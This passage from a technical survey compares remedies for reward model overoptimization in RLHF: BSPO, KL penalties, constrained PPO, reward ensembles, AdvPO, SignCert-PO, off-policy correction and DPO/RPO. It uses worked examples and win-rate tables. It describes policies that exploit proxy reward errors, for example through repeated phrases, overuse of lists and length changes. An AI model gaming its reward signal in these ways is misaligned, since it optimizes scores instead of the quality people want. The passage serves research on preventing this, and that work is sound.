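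Even where BSPO helped, it may not have prevented overoptimization entirely. With Pythia 1B, Dr.GRPO reached a win rate of 55.8% during training before falling to 21.0%. BSPO's final 40.4% is well above the end of that run but below its best point. (Stopping a run at its best point requires a judge that can recognize it.)

BSPO also took longer to train. Each step took 9.9 seconds instead of 7.5 with Pythia 1B (32% longer) and 13.4 instead of 10.7 with Qwen2.5 1.5B (25% longer). Dai and colleagues had described the extra computation as negligible, but they were comparing BSPO with PPO, which already trains a critic. If Ono and colleagues added a critic to run BSPO, that could account for much of the difference.

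### Possible reasons for the disagreement

Chance could explain BSPO's losses on AlpacaFarm, where it finished 6.5 and 4.1 points below the starting model, each in a single run. Dr.GRPO's results on the same task varied by 4 to 5 points between seeds. The 27-point deficit on TL;DR with Qwen2.5 3B is much too large for such variation to explain.

The change of judge is harder to rule out because it coincides with the change in model size. Ono and colleagues had a third model, Gemma-3-27B, rejudge the Pythia 1B summaries. BSPO won 21.9% of those comparisons and Dr.GRPO won 13.3%. Both rates fell, but BSPO stayed ahead. They did not report the same check for BSPO with the larger policies.

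Larger proxies may also leave less for BSPO to fix. Ono and colleagues found that the Pythia 2.8B proxy stayed accurate for longer during training than the 1B proxy. When Dr.GRPO can reach a win rate of 89.9%, the proxy is still a good training signal, and a constraint may do more harm than good. This explanation fits the TL;DR results but not the AlpacaFarm results, where Dr.GRPO overoptimized and BSPO failed to keep the policy above its starting level.

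The source of the preference data could make BSPO more restrictive. Ono and colleagues sampled both responses in every pair from the starting model, so the supported tokens are roughly those that this model would already write. UltraFeedback contains responses from many models, which gives the policy more room to change. However, BSPO's best result, with Qwen2.5 1.5B, came from data sampled from the starting model.

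Dai and colleagues also generated BSPO's training responses at a higher sampling temperature, 1.2 compared with 1.0 for Ono and colleagues. Higher temperatures make rare tokens more common. A token that is 5,000 times less likely than the most likely token at 1.0 is only about 1,200 times less likely at 1.2. BSPO may help more when the policy generates more of the tokens that BSPO penalizes.

One published sample suggests a weakness in the support test. When asked for seven iconic places in Colorado, the Qwen2.5 1.5B policy trained with BSPO listed "Denver, Colorado" four times. The answer's gold reward was −28.5, the lowest among the five training methods shown. Repetition can pass a token-by-token test because each repeated phrase makes the next one more predictable. The sample comes from a paper proposing a rival method, and one example doesn't show how often BSPO's answers failed this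 way.

The two versions of BSPO may also differ in ways that affect the results. Ono and colleagues wrote their own version from the original paper, tried thresholds of 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶, and kept the one with the highest gold win rate for each dataset. In their appendix, they describe BSPO as constraining policy updates to the support of the behavior policy, but they do not explain how they added this constraint to an algorithm without a critic. If they trained a critic and used a λ near 1, little of the penalty on isolated tokens would have reached the policy. If they penalized unsupported tokens directly, their version could have been stricter than the original.

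## How KL penalties, reward ensembles and other remedies compare

BSPO changes the values the critic learns. Most other remedies change the reward, and a few change the policy update or the reward model. All of them need a way to estimate which scores are wrong, and each method of estimating misses different errors.

### KL penalties

The KL penalty deducts ν · log(π(a_t|s_t) / π₀(a_t|s_t)) from each token's reward, so a token that has become twice as likely as under the starting model π₀ loses 0.69ν. Over a whole response, the deductions add up to ν times the logarithm of how many times more likely the response has become. This total has an upper limit because the response's probability cannot exceed 1. If π₀ gave each token of a 100-token response a probability of 0.1, a policy that always writes that response loses 230ν each time, or 2.3 reward points at ν = 0.01. If the proxy reward overrates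 the response by more than that, the error outweighs the penalty.

The KL penalty needs only a frozen copy of the starting model, π₀, and unlike BSPO's test, it accumulates over tokens. The 300-token response described earlier passes BSPO's test despite being very unlikely. If π₀ also gives each of its tokens a probability of about 0.001, the penalty at ν = 0.01 would subtract about 21 reward points from a policy that always wrote that response. This is a good reason to use both methods together.

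The KL penalty measures distance from the starting model, but the reward model's errors depend on distance from its own training data. These distances are roughly the same when annotators compare responses sampled from the starting model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that preference data usually come from other sources. The penalty then discourages responses that the reward model scores accurately but the starting model rarely generates. It also permits responses that are missing from the preference data if the starting model generates them often.

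Dai and colleagues compared BSPO with KL penalties of different strengths. Gold reward kept rising at larger KL distances with BSPO, but rose consistently only near the starting model with the KL penalty. Their preference data came from many models, so distance from the starting model was a poor guide to the reward model's reliability. The comparison therefore favored BSPO more than it would have if the data had been sampled from the starting model.

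Ono and colleagues sampled their data from the starting model, but a KL penalty alone still worked poorly for their smallest policy. They tried six coefficients from 0 to 0.2 for Dr.GRPO on TL;DR with Pythia 1B and selected 0.01 by gold win rate. Gold reward peaked at a KL divergence of about 100 and then fell. Stronger penalties kept the policy closer to the starting model but limited its improvement.

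The same experiments show why other remedies still need a KL penalty. At a KL coefficient of 0.001, gold reward collapsed even with SignCert-PO, the remedy Ono and colleagues proposed. At 0.005 and 0.01, SignCert-PO outperformed Dr.GRPO with the same penalty.

Another option is to replace the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, which is the sum of π²/π₀ over all choices, minus one. Huang and colleagues (2024) proposed this for learning from preference pairs, and Laidlaw and colleagues (2024) for reinforcement learning. The chi-squared divergence penalizes shifts toward rare choices much more heavily. Raising a choice's probability from 0.1% to 10% adds about 10 to the chi-squared divergence but only 0.46 to the KL divergence.

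In the earlier example of a support constraint, no KL coefficient gave an average gold reward above about 1.8. A chi-squared penalty with a coefficient of 0.1 puts 97.5% of the probability on the good token B and 2.5% on the overrated token C, for an average of 2.9. But if C's proxy reward were 800 instead of 6, all the probability would go to C even with this penalty.

### A ceiling on the proxy reward

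Constrained PPO stops increasing a proxy reward once it reaches a chosen level. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) developed it for rewards that combine several reward models. Each model has a point beyond which a higher score no longer means a better answer, and correlations between the models shift these points. The algorithm adjusts each model's weight during training to keep that model's score in the useful range.

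Dai and colleagues adapted the method to a single reward model. They ran PPO several times without a KL penalty, recorded the proxy reward at which gold reward started to fall, and used the most cautious value as the target. The policy then had to stay as close as possible to the starting model while keeping its average proxy reward at the target. The algorithm combined the two goals in one advantage:

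A = (1 − μ) · A_KL + μ · A_reward

The weight μ rises when the proxy reward is too low and falls when it is too high. μ can become negative, and training then pushes the proxy reward down. As a result, responses that the reward model scores accurately lose their advantage along with overrated ones.

Two policies with the same average proxy reward can have different average gold rewards, because they can reach that proxy average with different mixtures of responses. In the earlier value-penalty example, A, B and C had proxy rewards of 2, 3 and 8 and gold rewards of 1, 2.5 and −1. Always writing B gives an average proxy reward of 3 and an average gold reward of 2.5. Writing A five times out of six and C once also gives an average proxy reward of 3, but the average gold reward is 0.67.

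This explains how gold reward could keep changing in Dai and colleagues' runs while the proxy reward stayed near its target. Response length also varied unpredictably. Dai and colleagues attribute some of the instability to how the algorithm adjusts μ. The test did not cover the method's main strength, balancing several reward models. Choosing the target also requires gold scores in advance, which in practice means collecting human judgments of policies that have already overoptimized.

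### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble scores each response with k reward models and treats disagreement as a warning. The two usual formulas are

R_worst = min(R_1, …, R_k)

R_cautious = mean(R_1, …, R_k) − c · variance(R_1, …, R_k)

where c sets the strength of the penalty. If four models score a response 2 and a fifth scores it 7, the mean is 3. The worst-case score is 2, and the cautious score with c = 0.5 is 1. If all five models make the same mistake and score the response 7, both formulas return 7.

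In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. With best-of-n sampling, ensembles improved final gold reward by about 30% over single models, and by about 75% when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. Neither conservative formula led to overoptimization, even with 12,500 samples per prompt.

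With PPO, the ensembles reduced overoptimization but needed a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01) to stop it. A KL penalty alone needed a coefficient of 0.2 to stop it, which greatly reduced the final gold reward. The strongest argument for ensembles is that they handle errors that differ between models, so the KL penalty can be weaker.

Eisenstein and colleagues tested how often reward models make different errors. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and turned each into five reward models per task. The 25 reward models for each size and task had nearly identical accuracy on held-out data. But when choosing the best of 16 responses, two models with different pretraining seeds picked different responses more than half the time.

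Ensembles with different pretraining seeds worked best. In best-of-n sampling on TL;DR, the largest reward models reached average win rates of 85.3% individually, 87.3% in ensembles that shared a pretrained model, and 90% in ensembles with different pretraining seeds. Ensembles also helped in reinforcement learning, but all their members shared some errors. In one dialogue task, about 8% of the dataset's responses contained lists, compared with roughly half of the policy's responses after training against the ensemble. Summaries doubled in length in another task, and in a third they became shorter and left out numbers.

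Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles detect uncertainty near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the models may extrapolate in the same way. BSPO's support test does not depend on disagreement between the models, so it can penalize an unfamiliar token that they all overrate. But it would probably not stop the overuse of lists. If 8% of the training responses contain lists, the tokens that start them should easily pass a threshold of 0.0001.

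Ensembles can also penalize responses that a single model would score correctly, because one mistaken member is enough to lower the score. They also multiply the computation needed for scoring, which has led to designs that need less. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes one model with three scoring layers, which reduced overoptimization compared with standard PPO. According to the overview in *UMM-RM* (2025), ensembles of small trainable add-ons to a shared model work better than extra scoring layers alone. In both designs, the ensemble members share a pretrained model, so Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that they will also share many errors.

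Ono and colleagues' recent results for reward ensembles are mixed. On TL;DR, three-model ensembles did worse than Dr.GRPO with all four policies. With Pythia 1B, the ensemble's win rate was 6.1%, below the starting model's 15.7%. The ensemble's reward models were smaller than the policy, but using three full-size ones didn't help, and the win rate was 5.9%. On AlpacaFarm, ensembles beat both Dr.GRPO and BSPO.

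### Uncertainty from one reward model

AdvPO estimates uncertainty without an ensemble. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*. A reward model turns a response into a list of numbers, its embedding e, and its last layer computes the score as a weighted sum of those numbers. AdvPO estimates how well the training data determine the weights:

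U(x, y) = b · √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e)

The matrix M is the sum of e·eᵀ over all responses in the training data, plus a small constant on the diagonal. The number b sets the size of the confidence region. Suppose embeddings have two dimensions and M is diagonal with entries 100 and 1. A response with embedding (1, 0), a direction common in the training data, has an uncertainty of 0.1b, while one with embedding (0, 1) has an uncertainty of b.

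AdvPO then trains the policy against the worst set of weights in the confidence region. It measures the policy's reward relative to acceptable reference answers, which keeps the method from becoming too pessimistic. The total penalty is b · √(gᵀ M⁻¹ g), where g is the policy's average embedding minus the reference answers' average embedding.

AdvPO uses a single set of weights for all responses, so it is less pessimistic than a method that penalizes each response for its own uncertainty. This helps preserve accurate scores, but the penalty can miss problems. If two equally common responses deviate from the reference average in opposite unfamiliar directions, the deviations cancel, and both g and the penalty are zero. U also stays low when the reward model's embedding of a strange response is close to that of an ordinary one. The theoretical justification for the formula assumes an infinitely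 wide network, although Zhang and colleagues found that U also tracked the proxy's errors in a test with known rewards.

SignCert-PO asks a narrower question: how much would the last layer have to change before the policy update reversed direction? Ono and colleagues calculate the smallest change in the last layer's weights that would flip the sign of the advantage A_j, which in Dr.GRPO is the response's score minus its group's average:

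Δ_j = |A_j| / ‖h_j − h̄‖

Here h_j is the response's embedding and h̄ is the group average. SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by 1 − τ/Δ_j, where τ is a cutoff chosen from the values of Δ in the batch. Suppose two responses each have an advantage of 0.5 and τ is 0.2. If the first response's embedding is a distance of 2 from the average, its Δ is 0.25 and its multiplier is 0.2. If the second's is a distance of 5 from the average, its Δ is 0.1 and its multiplier is −1, so training makes that response less likely despite its high score.

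SignCert-PO needs neither the reward model's training data nor extra models, and it took about as long per step as Dr.GRPO. This table gives the final win rates in percent:

| Task and policy | Ensemble | AdvPO | SignCert-PO | BSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 6.1 | 47.0 | 60.0 | 40.4 |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 59.6 | 58.1 | 66.0 | 78.3 |
| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 38.1 | 69.1 | 72.0 | 50.0 |
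| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 3B | 81.8 | 90.0 | 91.2 | 63.1 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 38.3 | 36.0 | 48.6 | 31.3 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 46.9 | 48.6 | 50.8 | 43.8 |

SignCert-PO and AdvPO both beat BSPO in five of the six settings. Several of the results come from single runs, and Ono and colleagues wrote their own versions of AdvPO and BSPO.

Most of SignCert-PO's gain over Dr.GRPO with Pythia 1B came from discounting responses whose scores were close to the group average, so it may have little to do with detecting unfamiliar responses. When Ono and colleagues weighted responses only by the size of their advantage, the win rate was 54.3%, compared with 60.0% for the full method and 21.0% for Dr.GRPO. This weighting can also discard correct judgments about small differences in quality, while a response wrongly scored far from the average may keep most of its weight. With a proxy trained on 2.3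 million pairs, which Ono and colleagues believe had overfitted, Dr.GRPO reached 64.1% and the best SignCert-PO setting reached 56.1%.

### Changing the reward model

Developers can also try to make the reward model's scores reliable for more responses. Off-policy corrected reward modeling, which Ackermann and colleagues proposed in 2025, reweights the training data as the policy changes, so a response that has become ten times as likely counts ten times as much.

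Reweighting can improve accuracy on responses like the policy's current ones, while reducing it somewhat elsewhere. But it can't supply missing information. If the dataset has almost no such responses, a few examples receive most of the weight.

Ono and colleagues tested this correction on TL;DR with Pythia 1B, retraining the reward model after every 100,000 samples. The correction raised Dr.GRPO's win rate from 21.0% to 57.6%, well above BSPO's 40.4%, and SignCert-PO's from 60.0% to 62.3%. Each result with the correction comes from one run, so SignCert-PO's gain could be chance, but Dr.GRPO's is too large to dismiss.

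Other methods change how the reward model learns. One averages the parameters of several reward models, so scoring takes no more compute than with a single model. According to the *UMM-RM* overview, this makes the reward model more reliable on out-of-distribution responses.

BSPO should combine well with these methods because they are meant to extend the region where scores are reliable, which is where BSPO is meant to keep the policy. Dai and colleagues already used one such method, which regularizes the reward model's internal representations. If developers label new responses during training, they should also update β, or BSPO would keep penalizing tokens that the improved reward model can now score reliably. With ScoreLM, the same retraining updates both the reward model and β.

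An ensemble could also score supported responses while BSPO penalizes unsupported tokens. Combining BSPO with SignCert-PO is harder because SignCert-PO's exact formula applies to whole responses, and Ono and colleagues offer only an approximation for the token-level advantages in PPO.

### Learning directly from preference pairs

Direct preference optimization (DPO) avoids a separate reward model. It trains the policy on the preference pairs by minimizing

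−log σ(ν · log(π(y_w|x) / π₀(y_w|x)) − ν · log(π(y_l|x) / π₀(y_l|x)))

The loss falls when the preferred response y_w gains probability relative to the rejected response y_l, even if both become less likely. For example, if the log-probability of y_w drops by 2 and that of y_l by 5, the loss decreases, although the policy is now only 14% as likely to write y_w as before. The lost probability goes to other responses, which may not appear in the data.

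*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) presents regularized preference optimization (RPO), which adds a supervised loss that keeps the probability of a set of baseline responses high. The derivation starts from a policy trained against an adversarially chosen reward model, much like AdvPO's worst case, but the resulting algorithm needs no reward model.

Dai and colleagues compared both methods with their own:

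| Method | Win rate against Alpaca-7B | Win rate against PPO | Win rate against BSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 65.9% | 62.3% | 26.3% |
| RPO | 70.6% | 66.6% | 29.7% |

The BSPO paper stresses that overoptimization means something different for DPO, where the policy can overfit the preference pairs and generalize poorly but does not generate responses for a reward model to overrate. The paper attributes BSPO's advantage to exploration, since reinforcement learning can find good responses outside the dataset.

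That advantage depends on the reward model remaining useful during exploration. In Ono and colleagues' experiments on TL;DR with Pythia 1B, DPO had a final win rate of 49.2%, compared with 40.4% for BSPO.

| Remedy | What it changes | What it needs | Effect on responses the reward model judges well | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSPO | Values | An estimate of β | None, once the policy avoids unsupported tokens | Supported tokens can form an overrated response |
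| KL penalty | Reward | The starting model | Discourages those the starting model rarely wrote | Large reward errors outweigh it |
| Constrained PPO | Balance between reward and KL penalty | Gold scores in advance | Stops favoring them at the target | Gold reward drifts |
| Ensemble | Reward | Several reward models | Lowers their scores if the models disagree | The models share errors |
| AdvPO | Reward | The reward model's training data | Usually small near the data | The embedding hides unfamiliar features |
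| SignCert-PO | Policy update | The reward model's last layer | Weakens or reverses updates when scores are close | Confident errors keep their weight |
| Off-policy correction | Reward model | Training data and repeated retraining | May change their scores | The data contain no similar responses |
| DPO and RPO | Training objective | Preference pairs | Not applicable | The policy overfits the pairs |
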